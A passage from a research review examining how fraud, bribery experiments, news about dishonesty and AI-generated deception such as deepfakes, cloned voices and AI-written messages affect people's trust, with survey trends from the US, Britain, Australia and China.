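Banerjee (2015), in *Corruption, Norm Violation and Decay in Social Capital*, used a better comparison. At a management institute in Delhi, one student played a "citizen" who earned a prize of 400 tokens by completing a counting task. Another played a "public official" who could demand some or all of the prize as a bribe. A citizen who refused to pay lost the prize. Other pairs played a game with the same payoffs but neutral wording. Finishing the task only qualified the first student for a share, and the second student proposed how to divide the tokens. Everyone then played a trust game with a different stranger.

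The citizens sent an average of 205 of their 400 tokens, while their counterparts in the neutral game sent 261, a gap of about 0.4 SD. A third group, which had played no earlier game, sent 257. The bribery game thus lowered trust and the neutral game did not change it, although the difference between the citizens and the third group is only borderline significant.

Money does not explain the difference in trust, because the officials demanded less (183 tokens on average) than the students who divided the tokens in the neutral game proposed to keep (269). Other students, who only rated the games, judged the average bribe demand less socially appropriate than the average division. Banerjee concludes that breaking a social norm lowers people's expectations of others, and therefore their trust. The citizens were still as trustworthy as anyone else when a stranger sent them tokens.

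This agrees with fraud victims' reports that the betrayal hurts more than losing the money. But nobody lied to the participants in either experiment. The selfish partner and the corrupt official both acted openly, so the results don't show whether deception does extra damage.

### Reading about dishonest strangers

Most people hear about many more frauds than they experience. Liang (2026), in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, tested the effect of a single news story on 1,973 people in mainland China. One group read about a restaurant manager who broke food safety rules by not changing his frying oil for a long time. Another read about a seller of fried dough sticks who changed his oil every day, and a third read no story. All three groups then answered on a seven-point scale whether most people in society can be trusted.

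The story about the manager lowered trust by 0.43 SD, and the one about the honest seller raised it by 0.23 SD. The trust question left out the usual wording about being careful, so the fall does not simply reflect greater caution. It would be about one point on the European Social Survey's 0–10 scale. The fall is almost five times the loss of trust among victims of property crime in the Australian panel, but reading about old frying oil is unlikely to do more lasting harm to trust than a burglary.

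Liang ran the experiment online over four days in February 2023 and did not question the participants again. Their average age was 29, 82% had a higher education and 67% were women, so the effect sizes may not apply to the Chinese population as a whole. Some participants may have guessed which answer Liang expected. Food safety is a well-known worry in China, so participants may have taken the manager as typical of many others. A story about an unfamiliar kind of dishonesty might have had less effect.

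Hassan and Morton (2015), in *Negative Campaigns and Interpersonal Trust*, tested accusations rather than an established offence. They showed news reports to 224 students at an Egyptian university. Three groups saw mock coverage of an invented student election, in which the two candidates accused each other of fraud and misuse of public funds, attacked each other's policies, or made only positive pledges. A control group watched reports about marine science and golf. In a trust game afterwards, the control group sent 25% of its money. The share was 15 percentage points lower after the accusations and 9 points lower after the policy attacks, though the second result is borderline. Positive pledges made no detectable difference.

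The students knew the election was invented, so it could not have taught them anything about real people. As in Bonn, the likely mechanism is that dishonesty was on their minds when they had to decide about a stranger. The result is imprecise because only 112 students were senders, 28 for each version. Each version also ran in only two sessions, so a difference between sessions could be mistaken for an effect of the reports.

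The best evidence on the other side comes from Britain. In 2022, Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite gave 875 people one of four short articles for their study *Effects of cooperative and uncooperative narratives on trust during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The first article described Britons who had broken pandemic rules, refused vaccines and used fake Covid passes. The second described Britons who had followed the rules, the third described the disease, and the fourth was about terns. Participants then played a trust game with £2.

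Senders passed on 50% of their money after reading about the rule-breakers, 52.7% after reading about people who complied, 49.5% after reading about the disease and 53% after reading about the tern. All these differences could be due to chance. Answers to the general trust question and trust in the government did not change detectably either. Readers had taken in the articles, since those who read about the rule-breakers agreed more strongly that vaccines are necessary (9.1 out of 10, against 8.3 for those who read about the tern).

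This null result is compatible with a fall in trust of up to 12 points, or nearly 0.4 SD, among people who read about rule-breakers compared with those who read about a tern. Galdikiene and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a difference of 5 percentage points, but people's choices varied much more than they had assumed. The article also told British readers little that was new, because by mid-2022 they already knew how their neighbours had behaved in the pandemic.

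In Baptista's (2021) University of Brasília thesis, reminders of political corruption lowered social trust among right-wing and centrist participants but not left-wing ones, and only in a morally loaded context. An effect found only in some subgroups and settings is more likely to be due to chance than one found across a whole sample.

The table converts the main results to standard deviations. Liang's figure is for a survey answer and the others are for money sent.

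| Experiment | Bad example and comparison | People per group | Gap in trust (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwerter and Zimmermann | Selfish partner, against fair partner | About 48 | −0.9 |
| Hassan and Morton | Personal attacks, against neutral news | 28 | −0.75 |
| Banerjee | Bribery game, against neutral wording | About 45 | −0.4 |
| Liang | Dishonest manager, against no story | About 660 | −0.43 |
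| Galdikiene and colleagues | Rule-breakers, against a seabird | About 109 | −0.1 (could be chance) |

The two largest gaps come from small experiments. With 28 people per group, a gap must exceed about half an SD to be statistically significant, so a significant result probably overstates the true effect. Liang's sample is large enough to avoid this problem, and 0.4 SD or less is a more reasonable estimate of the one-off effect than 0.75 or 0.9.

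### Whether bad examples weigh more than good ones

Liang's two stories directly measure negativity bias. The bad story changed trust nearly twice as much as the good one, a weaker bias than the threefold weight in the earlier worked example. The effects differ in size by 0.20 SD, with a margin of error of 0.18, so the true ratio could be much closer to one.

The comparison is also fair only if the two stories were equally strong. Both were about frying oil, but a manager who endangers his customers may be a more striking example of dishonesty than a seller who changes his oil daily is of honesty. Hassan and Morton's result has the same weakness, because a candidate's promises are easy to disbelieve. In Bonn, where the good and bad outcomes were exact opposites, there was no sign that the bad one had more influence.

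Surprise could produce the same pattern even if people are not especially sensitive to bad news. Paxton and Glanville found that trust changes most when people's surroundings do not match their earlier trust. If surprise is the explanation, bad news should affect trusting people most, and suspicious people should respond more to good news.

Liang looked for a cultural explanation instead. Before reading the stories, half the participants described what they had in common with family and friends, and the other half described how they differed. This was meant to bring collectivist or individualist values to mind, but it did not significantly change the asymmetry. People who described themselves as more collectivist seemed to respond more to the honest seller, but they answered the questions about collectivism after reading the stories, so Liang treats this only as an idea for later research.

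People's behaviour shows a similar asymmetry. Dimant, Gächter and Nosenzo (2020), in *Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, found that participants who knew of nothing in common with their peers copied them when they broke a norm but not when they kept it. Those who knew of something in common copied them in both cases. The study measured conduct rather than trust, but its result suggests how distrust could become justified, since strangers become less honest if people copy anonymous cheats.

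### News about crime and corruption outside the laboratory

Newspapers offer a more realistic test, because people read them without a researcher asking them to. *I Read the News Today, Oh Boy* (Velásquez, Medina and colleagues, 2018) measured how many square centimetres Peruvian newspapers gave to crime in each province from 2013 to 2017. It compared short-term jumps in that space with answers to a national survey on whether people expected to become victims of crime in the next 12 months.

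Negative crime news raised the share of people who expected to become victims and positive crime news lowered it, but each square centimetre of negative news had more than three times the effect. Recent victims reacted less than other people, perhaps because they could rely on their own experience. Over the same years, the share of Peruvians who had been victims fell to just above 20%, while the share who expected to become victims rose to around 80%.

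Velásquez and colleagues controlled for the number of crime stories, so their estimates concern how prominently newspapers covered crime. They argue that people learn about the shocking crimes behind jumps in prominence almost entirely from the press. Some readers may have heard of these crimes from neighbours or television, in which case the estimates overstate the effect of newspapers.

Their findings on trust concern institutions. Bad news about crime lowered trust in municipal governments and harmed the reputation of the courts. It did not change trust in the police, though people rated police work differently. A Peruvian who expects to be robbed may still think most people are honest, since a robbery takes only one robber. The study is therefore good evidence that news changes how dangerous people think the world is, but only indirect evidence about generalised trust.

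Some Italian supermarkets let customers scan their own goods, and staff audit a random selection of checkouts. Gulino and Masera (2023), in *Contagious Dishonesty*, found that the probability of stealing, by declaring less than was in the trolley, rose by 16% after a local corruption scandal broke. The data covered nearly 300,000 audited checkouts, and the increase lasted four days, according to the American Economic Association's *Scandals and moral breakdown* (2023). The shoppers may have decided that everyone cheats, which would be a loss of trust, or they may have felt less bound by the rules. The press may also have stopped covering the story by the fifth day, so the result does not show whether the effect would have faded under continuing coverage.

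Longer exposure can have longer-lasting effects. Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers asked American internet users to make either Fox News or the Huffington Post their browser's homepage during the 2018 election campaign. After eight weeks the participants appeared to trust the media less, and the researchers could still detect the effect nearly a year later. The experiment tested partisan news rather than fraud, and measured trust in an institution rather than generalised trust, but it suggests that not every effect of news disappears within days.

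### Why large effects in minutes can leave small ones in panels

Liang's estimate of 0.43 SD and the panel studies' estimates of 0.09 SD or less for property crime may be compatible. Suppose a story immediately lowers trust by 0.43 SD and the effect then halves at regular intervals. A panel survey that interviews people at random times over the following year would find the average effect shown in the last column.

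| Time for half the effect to fade | Effect after 30 days (SD) | Average over the year (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| 1 week | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 month | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 2 months | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If the effect halves every week, hardly any panel could detect it. Even if it halves only every two months, it would look about as small as the effect of property crime in Australia. The rate of fading is a guess, because Liang, Schwerter and Zimmermann, Banerjee, Hassan and Morton, and Galdikiene and colleagues all measured trust only once after the bad example. The four days in the Italian supermarkets suggest that the effect fades quickly, but the Australian figures for serious financial loss show no clear recovery within a year. A ruinous personal loss probably affects trust for longer than a story about a restaurant.

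The effect fades partly because people stop thinking about the manager. Someone who has just read about him is likely to picture him when asked about "most people", but a panel interviewer who calls four months later doesn't mention him.

People also have honest encounters in ordinary life, which an experiment leaves out. Between reading a story and answering a panel interview, a reader may buy lunch from dozens of strangers and get the right change from cashiers. On the learning account, these encounters offset the story. If recent experience crowds out older experience, as the Bonn results suggest, they also make the reader less likely to think of the manager. Someone who keeps reading similar stories benefits much less from honest encounters, because a new bad example may arrive before the last one has faded.

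The comparison groups differ as well. Liang's third group had read no story that day, but they had presumably seen plenty of bad news in earlier weeks. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more story and cannot show how much people would trust others if they had read none. Panel comparisons cannot detect even that effect if victims and non-victims read the same story.

A modest extension of Liang's design would settle much of this. Researchers could ask half the readers the trust question immediately and the other half a month later, and send some of the second half a new story every week in between. The delayed readers who saw only one story would show how fast its effect fades, and those who got weekly stories would show whether the effects add up or people get used to them.

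## Experiments and polls on AI-made deception

Liang's story about a dishonest restaurant manager lowered readers' trust in people within minutes, but the dishonesty did not involve AI. Researchers who study AI-made deception have mostly measured narrower kinds of trust, such as trust in news, in online content or in the author of one message, so their work is mainly evidence about channel trust and institutional trust.

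### A picture quiz at the Süddeutsche Zeitung

The strongest evidence on news comes from an experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In February and March 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2025) randomly gave readers one of two quizzes. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The control group saw real pictures and had to say in which countries they were taken.

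According to slides that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026, 17,199 people took a quiz, and those in the AI group got 28% of answers right, compared with 88% in the control group. Random guessing would have scored 25% on the AI quiz, because each question had four possible answers, including "both" and "none". Most people in the AI group thus learned from the quiz that they could not tell the pictures apart.

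Among readers who took the AI quiz, concern about disinformation rose by 0.3 SD and trust in news fell by 0.1 SD. The trust figure combines ratings of six outlets and platforms: the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok. Trust in each fell by about 0.05 SD. For the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, this was 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3, equivalent to one reader in fifty lowering their rating by one point.

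Campante and colleagues could track newspaper use for about 6,000 of these readers. In the first three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the paper's pages 2.5% more often than the control group. Within three weeks the difference had shrunk to less than 1% and could have been due to chance. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, retention was 1.1% higher in the AI group, where roughly 29 in every 1,000 readers had cancelled, compared with 41 in the control group.

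These readers were unusual because 94% already subscribed to the paper. Heavy readers accounted for the extra visits, and light readers did not change their habits. People who trust no newspaper might respond to the same quiz by reading less news.

It is unclear how long the fall in trust lasted. A second survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no effect of the quiz on concern or trust. Campante and colleagues list this survey under longer-run outcomes but do not say whether these people had taken the quiz a year earlier. The survey was large enough to detect a rise in concern like the original one, but for most outlets it was too small to detect falls in trust as slight as the original ones. Almost everyone gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the top rating anyway.

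### Why people might use a source more while trusting it less

Campante and colleagues explain the combination with a model in which readers want accurate reports and choose outlets by how much error they expect. If the expected error is 1 at a careful newspaper and 2 on a social media platform, and AI fakes add 2 to each, the figures become 3 and 4. The platform's error was double the newspaper's and is now only a third higher, so readers have less reason to pay for the newspaper.

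The result reverses if the newspaper can check its pictures. If it keeps out three-quarters of the extra error, its error rises only to 1.5, while the platform's still rises to 4. Readers are right to trust the newspaper a little less than before, but it is worth more to them because the platform's error is more than two and a half times as high. These numbers are invented to illustrate the model, in which a trusted source gains from AI fakes only if it can protect its readers from a large enough share of them.

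The counterpart in private life would be to rely more on friends, familiar shops and people someone can vouch for. Madoff's case suggested something similar, since advisers with close ties to their clients lost much less money. Such caution would protect people from fraud, but they would also deal with fewer honest strangers, and on the learning account those dealings restore generalised trust. Nobody has tested whether people respond to AI-enabled fraud in this way.

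The researchers have since run a larger trial with videos. They planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three groups, according to the trial's registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). One group would be emailed an article and a quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another a different article, and the third nothing. The trial ran in September and October 2025, and the registry marks it as completed but lists no results. Its main outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so it is unlikely to add much about trust.

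### Doubts about genuine news

In 2020, the political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an early test of whether people believe deepfakes, using a BuzzFeed video in which a fake Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. According to Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here*, one group of Britons saw a four-second clip of the insult, and another saw the first 26 seconds, without the part revealing that the video was fake. A third group saw the whole video, which explains how deepfakes work. The deceptive versions left more people uncertain than misled, and that uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media.

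Vaccari and Chadwick randomly assigned which video each participant watched, but they did not randomise how uncertain participants felt. People who already distrusted social media may have been readier to say they were unsure, so the evidence that uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media is weaker than the evidence that the deepfake made people uncertain.

Later experiments tested whether warnings about AI make people doubt genuine news too. In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed 897 Canadians one of two short videos about AI tools, or no video. One video demonstrated how to create a false report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes, and the other how to make a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes. Participants then saw four genuine and four AI-generated news items and said whether each event had happened.

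People who had watched the Putin video called more items fake than people who had watched nothing, with an odds ratio of 1.16, or about 4 percentage points when people call roughly half the items fake. The increase was no smaller for genuine items than for false ones, so the video produced undue mistrust without helping people tell the two apart. People in every group did this barely better than chance. The effect is small, and it is somewhat fragile because a separate test of each person's overall leaning towards "fake" found no significant difference between the groups.

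DeLiema and colleagues' training reduced undue mistrust, perhaps because it taught people what to check. Tulin and colleagues' video, which had the opposite effect, gave no such advice, and most viewers of the Putin version reported feeling scared. News reports about AI fraud usually resemble the video more than the training.

People also doubt genuine photographs even without a warning. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 British adults read the same article about protests in California, with either the original agency photograph or an AI-generated copy of the scene, each with or without a label. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47% said AI had made it, compared with 46% for the unlabelled AI image. Crediting the photographer reduced the share who doubted the real picture only to 43%.

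On average, neither the AI image nor the labels changed how many people wanted the publisher's newsletter. But people who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real, and they rated the publisher's quality lower. Adena and colleagues conclude that what people believe about the image matters more than whether AI made it. The evidence for this is weaker than for the average result, because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random. Participants decided about the newsletter before anyone asked them about the image, so some may have said it was AI-generated because they already disliked the publisher.

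### The liar's dividend and the war in Sudan

When people doubt genuine recordings, anyone embarrassed by one can more easily dismiss it as fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied it in Sudan, where the army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023.

In June 2023 someone leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others discussing the 2018 revolution and its leaders in terms that caused outrage. In July Ardol announced on X that opponents had made it with AI, but investigators found that it was authentic. Mohamed classified 105 of the most popular comments on the post and found that 91% distrusted it and only 2% accepted the claim about AI, so Ardol's attempt to exploit the liar's dividend failed.

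The commenters' reasons suggest that dismissing the recording as AI-made might work better today. About 35% of the reasons were that AI could not have produced the recording, which contained inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That argument was sensible in 2023, but it becomes weaker as voice cloning improves. Others pointed to Ardol's bad reputation, a reason that better technology would not weaken.

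Supporters of the army had more success with a rumour that Hemedti, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, had died early in the war. They dismissed later evidence that he was alive as AI-generated. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed people who had heard the rumour. Of the 378 who had since seen a video of him, 53% believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

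Mohamed also examined a recording that really was fake. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared a cloned voice of the army's leader apparently discussing attacks on civilians. Of 106 popular comments, 82% were distrustful, but only about 10% of the reasons concerned AI. Commenters more often attacked the presenter. Some accepted the recording as genuine and defended what the general had supposedly said. Mohamed concludes that political loyalty shaped their judgements more than skill at detecting fakes.

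AI deepfakes were still rare on Sudanese social media when Mohamed wrote, so suspicion had spread faster than the fakes. Channel trust can evidently fall through indirect exposure alone. However, popular comments on X are a poor sample of public opinion, and these came from a country at war where people already distrusted the media. They also concern recordings and politicians, and a Sudanese person who thinks every video of Hemedti is fake may still trust strangers.

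### Suspecting the person behind the message

People who doubt a personal message can come to doubt its author too. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, ran three experiments on whether people trust Airbnb hosts less if they believe that AI wrote the hosts' profiles. Participants did trust these hosts less, but only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. The researchers call this the Replicant Effect. A plausible reason is that an AI-written profile reveals something about a host only if other hosts have written their own.

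People now face the mixed case. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, describes the bookshop as an example. It also summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which telling people about AI use lowered their trust, whether or not they had already suspected it.

The lower trust need not mean that people take AI use as a sign of bad character. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this with 399 people in two studies. Participants imagined receiving a message from an acquaintance, and some saw a label saying AI had helped write it. In the first study, they rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send such a message. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. If an apology scores 8 for warm people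 and 2 for cold people, the result is 0.8, which makes it good evidence of warmth. A result of 0.5 would mean the message is not evidence of warmth or coldness.

The AI label moved both kinds of message closer to 0.5, so an apology became weaker evidence that the sender was warm, and blame became weaker evidence that the sender was cold. In the second study, people who thanked or apologised seemed less warm if they had used AI, but people who bragged or blamed others did not.

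In the learning account, kind and honest encounters offset bad ones. If people discount friendly messages because AI may have written them, strangers have fewer ways to show that they are decent. A fraud is still just as strong evidence of dishonesty, because the victim loses the money whoever wrote the message. Suspicion of AI could therefore slow the recovery of trust even if it never made anyone think worse of a particular sender. Khadpe and colleagues studied imagined messages, mostly between people who knew each other, so this is conjecture.

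Most recipients don't know whether a message is AI-written. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested how this affects their impressions of the sender. In November 2024 they asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from Alex, who was thanking a friend, applying for a job as a nanny or data analyst, or giving a colleague feedback. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but Zhu and Molnar gave four groups different information. The table shows each group's average rating, on a scale where 0 is the average for everyone.

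| What participants learned | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote the email alone | +0.39 |
| AI may have written it | +0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing about AI judged Alex as favourably as those who believed he had written every word, even though 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Participants could be suspicious, but only when something prompted them.

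Zhu and Molnar also worked out how suspicious the uncertain group was. If people weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities, and *p* is the chance that AI wrote the email, then

0.13 = *p* × (−0.94) + (1 − *p*) × 0.39.

This gives a *p* of about one in five. Even after a reminder, participants reacted as if Alex had probably written the email himself.

AI can also make strangers seem more trustworthy. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected political paragraphs that people had written alone, and others that AI had written for the same people, who could edit them. In June 2026, 802 British readers played a trust game in which they could send each of these people up to 20p. Nobody mentioned AI to the readers. They sent 1.56p more on average when AI had written the paragraph.

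The gap was 2.49p where AI had greatly changed readers' impression of the author, but 0.58p where it had changed it little. AI-written paragraphs made their authors seem friendlier, more confident and much better educated. The authors were ordinary survey participants, but a fraudster could use the same tools to gain the same advantage.

Disclosure can reverse the effect. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment in which 3,552 people played economic games in pairs. Players showed less trust, trustworthiness, fairness and cooperation when large language models were involved. Together, these experiments suggest that AI harms trust between people mainly when they know or suspect it is present. Better imitation could postpone that harm, but each scandal that makes people think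 about AI could trigger it.

### What the 2026 polls measured

Polls in 2026 found much more suspicion than Zhu and Molnar did. Three of the polls came from companies that could benefit from that suspicion. Malwarebytes sells security software, iProov sells biometric identity checks, and Tools for Humanity develops a system that lets people prove online that they are human.

Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reports the Malwarebytes survey, and SecurityBrief UK's *AI deepfakes trigger 'Great Trust Recession' online* (2026) reports the iProov survey. Stanton's *Nearly two thirds (64%) say digital scams and fraud have increased* (2026) summarises the third survey, which the polling firm Public First carried out.

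| Sponsor | Who answered | Main finding, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Malwarebytes | 1,500 adults in the US, UK, Austria, Germany and Switzerland | 85% can no longer tell what is real from AI-generated content (66% in 2025) |
| iProov | 2,000 people in the UK and US | 48% question the authenticity of almost everything they encounter online |
| Tools for Humanity | UK adults | 53% trust what they see online less because of the rise in AI content |

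The first finding is credible despite its sponsor, because readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* did little better than guess, and Adena and colleagues' participants suspected a real photograph as often as a fake one. The increase from 66% to 85% in a year is harder to interpret, since the two figures are comparable only if Malwarebytes asked similar people the same question both times.

In the third finding, people who say they trust online content less "because of the rise in AI-generated content" are reporting both a change in their trust and its cause, and they may be wrong about either. Someone whose trust had fallen for other reasons could easily agree. A better poll would ask people every year how much they trust what they see online, without mentioning AI.

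In the iProov survey, 52% of respondents said they now visited only trusted news websites, and 26% said they spent less time on social media to avoid fake content. Campante and colleagues' model predicts this move towards trusted sources. However, the readers in their study increased their visits by only 2.5%, and the increase was brief, so people probably overstate how much they have changed.

None of these findings concerns the honesty of people in general. One respondent to the Malwarebytes survey, who had received a call in a cloned voice, reported being "much more cautious with unknown numbers", which is a loss of channel trust. Some others wanted more contact in person, which suggests they had not stopped trusting people. Stanton reports that 75% of British adults would prefer to interact only with verified real people online. Wanting to know that an account belongs to a human is different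 from doubting that people are honest, and may even imply some confidence in them.

Stated suspicion in the polls also reveals little about behaviour. A few months after nearly half of iProov's respondents said they doubted almost everything online, readers in Röttger and colleagues' study sent more of their money to writers whose paragraphs were AI-written.

### The question nobody has asked

No published study appears to have asked people the general trust question after exposing them to AI-made deception. Röttger and colleagues' trust game and Dvorak and colleagues' experiment come closest, but they measured trust in a particular partner and did not involve fraud. Experiments have therefore neither directly supported nor refuted the claim that deepfakes and cloned voices erode trust in people in general.

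The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment could have tested for an effect on generalised trust by asking one more question. With about 8,600 readers in each group, Campante and colleagues would probably have detected a fall of about 0.04 SD, or a tenth of a point on a 0–10 scale. A sample that large is necessary because the quiz lowered trust in each news outlet by only about 0.05 SD, and any effect on trust in people would probably be smaller.

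A quiz about pictures is also a mild kind of deception, since no one tries to cheat the participants. Researchers could instead show one group a report of a fraud by a caller with a cloned voice, a second group the same report with a human impersonator, and a third group an unrelated story. If trust in people fell equally in the first two groups, the cause would be fraud in general, and AI would matter only by making it more common. If trust fell further in the first group, the use of AI would itself reduce trust. Asking about trust in phone calls as well would show whether people become warier of each other or only of phone calls.

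## Fraud and trust across countries and decades

Nobody has asked the general trust question after showing people AI-made deception, but survey organisations have asked it for decades while other kinds of fraud spread. Card fraud, phishing (fake messages that ask for personal information) and fake online shops affected millions of people before generative AI existed. If widespread deception erodes generalised trust, trust should have fallen in countries where fraud grew, unless something else raised it.

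### How much fraud has grown

Police figures are a poor guide to the growth of fraud, because most victims never contact the police. For the Home Office's *Public attitudes to cyber crime and fraud* (2025), Ipsos interviewed 2,178 people in Great Britain in August 2022. Only 8% of victims had reported their latest fraud or cyber crime to the police, and 7% had reported it to Action Fraud. In the year to March 2025, reports to Action Fraud fell by 4%, even though the Office for National Statistics estimated from its victim survey that fraud in England and Wales rose by 31%, from 3.2 to 4.2 million incidents.

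That is the highest total since the survey began to measure fraud in the year to March 2017, and later estimates are similar. Bank and credit account fraud, at 2.4 million incidents, was about as common as in 2017. All other fraud grew by 88%, from 910,000 incidents to 1.7 million. That puts the 2017 total at roughly 3.3 million, about the same as in 2024, so the survey shows a recent jump rather than steady growth. It has no estimates for the years to March 2021 and March 2022, when the pandemic interrupted interviews, so it would have missed a temporary surge then.

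In Australia, the number of card fraud victims rose from 1.1 million in 2014–15 to 2.3 million in 2024–25, or about one person in ten, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud* (2026). Because the population also grew, each person's risk less than doubled. The Bureau counts scams separately, and the share of people who fell for one, defined as responding to a fraudulent request or offer, dropped from 3.1% in 2023–24 to 2.7% in 2024–25. But in another Australian survey, reported by Cyber Daily, the share of respondents who had been victims of fraud or scams rose from 9.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in 2025. Even victim surveys can therefore give conflicting evidence about whether deception is becoming more common.

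The United States has long-running data on trust but no yearly victim survey of fraud to compare with it, and China does not appear to have such a survey either.

### American trust since 1972

The share of Americans who say most people can be trusted, rather than that you can't be too careful, fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, according to Silver, Keeter and colleagues' *Americans’ Trust in One Another* (2025). A Pew Research Center poll of 36,908 people in 2023–24 also found 34%. Most of the fall came before online fraud was common. *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an unsigned Well-Being in America analysis of the General Social Survey, puts the share at 49% in 1984 and below about 35% ever since 2000. The figure barely changed after 2000, as Americans moved their shopping and banking online.

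The same analysis reports that only 24.8% gave the trusting answer in 2024, the lowest share on record. The fall of nine points in six years is probably due in large part to changes in the survey. According to NORC, the research organisation that runs the General Social Survey, interviews were mostly in person until 2018, mainly online in 2021, and a mix of face-to-face and web in 2024. In the original version of the question, "depends" is a possible answer, and people may choose it more readily when they see it on a screen than when they have to volunteer it to an interviewer. On the version that accepts "depends" only from telephone respondents who volunteer it, the trusting share in the survey's raw counts was 40% in 2021, 33% in 2022 and 34% in 2024.

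Pew Research Center's *Methodology* compares three forms of the question, none of which shows a fall in trust since 2018. The 2018 figure in the table's top row comes from the General Social Survey, and the other figures come from Pew.

| Answers people could choose | Trusting share in 2018 | Latest trusting share |
|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted, or you can't be too careful | 34% | 34% (2023–24) |
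| Most people can be trusted, or most people can't be trusted | 52% | 55% (February 2025) |
| Four levels of trust in most people, from "a great deal" to "not at all" (the share is for the top two) | About 60% | About 60% (March 2025) |

Comparing the top two rows helps separate caution from distrust. If fraud had made Americans warier without lowering their opinion of others, the share in the top row should have fallen while the share in the second row stayed the same, but neither fell. Silver and colleagues do mention that the share who trust most people is about ten points lower than a decade ago. If so, most of that drop came before 2018, and the General Social Survey did not record a drop that large.

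Pew also asked the same 4,451 people the question in March 2020 and February 2025. Over those five years, 14% became trusting, 11% stopped being trusting, and 73% gave the same answer both times. People who did not live comfortably were more likely to lose trust, which fits the Australian finding that financial trouble lowers it. The first interviews took place about a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, which makes them an unusual starting point.

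A Gallup series looks more like a decline. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 51% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the American people in 2026, down from 54% in 2024. That question concerns people's judgement as citizens of a democracy, and someone may think her neighbours are honest but vote foolishly.

### Trust in other countries

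| Country | Trust in most people | Fraud in victim surveys |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 46% in 1972, 34% in 2018, 34% in 2023–24 | No yearly series |
| Britain | Up by about 10 points or more over two decades | England and Wales: about 3.3 million incidents in 2017, 3.2 million in 2024, 4.2 million in 2025 |
| Australia | 55% in 2019, 61% in 2020, 50% in 2025 | Card fraud victims: 1.1 million in 2014–15, 2.3 million in 2024–25 |
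| China | Higher in 2021 than in 2005 | No yearly series |

Silver and colleagues cite World Values Survey data showing that trust rose by around ten percentage points or more over two decades in Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore. A ten-point rise is about 0.2 SD, as large as the fall in trust that the Australian panel suggests for someone who suffers both a crime and a major financial loss in one year. The European Social Survey, which uses a 0–10 scale, also shows that many European publics have become more trusting.

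This is evidence against the idea that the growth of online life, with its fraud, inevitably makes people trust each other less. It is little help in judging the effect of Britain's recent jump in fraud, because that round of the World Values Survey ended in 2022. Trust may also have started to fall in some places since then. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that overall trust in most people fell between 2023 and 2025, according to the Meath Chronicle's *Level of trust in most people down, figures show* (2026).

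The Nordic countries have the highest trust, at over 60% in Our World in Data, compared with about 26% in France and Italy. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries to choose between "most people can be trusted" and "most people can't be trusted". The trusting share ranged from 14% in Turkey to 83% in Sweden, and Pew Research Center's *Views of other people and views about political reform* puts France at 44% and Italy at 43%. Much of the difference between the two sources must come from the wording, since Pew did not offer the "careful" answer.

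Nordic countries have high social trust, and their residents pay for almost everything electronically, which gives fraudsters plenty of opportunities. High trust can therefore coexist with exposure to fraud, but a high level of trust doesn't show whether trust is rising or falling, and Nordic trust might have been higher still with less fraud.

China's record is harder to interpret. In *Dynamic Changes in Generalized Trust Among the Chinese Public*, Gao and Ma (2024) analysed 95,283 answers from nine rounds of the Chinese General Social Survey between 2003 and 2021. After adjusting for age and year of birth, they found that trust dipped from 2003 to 2005, rose markedly by 2010, and rose again from 2017 to 2021. Over these years, telephone and online fraud became serious enough for China to pass a dedicated law against it in 2022.

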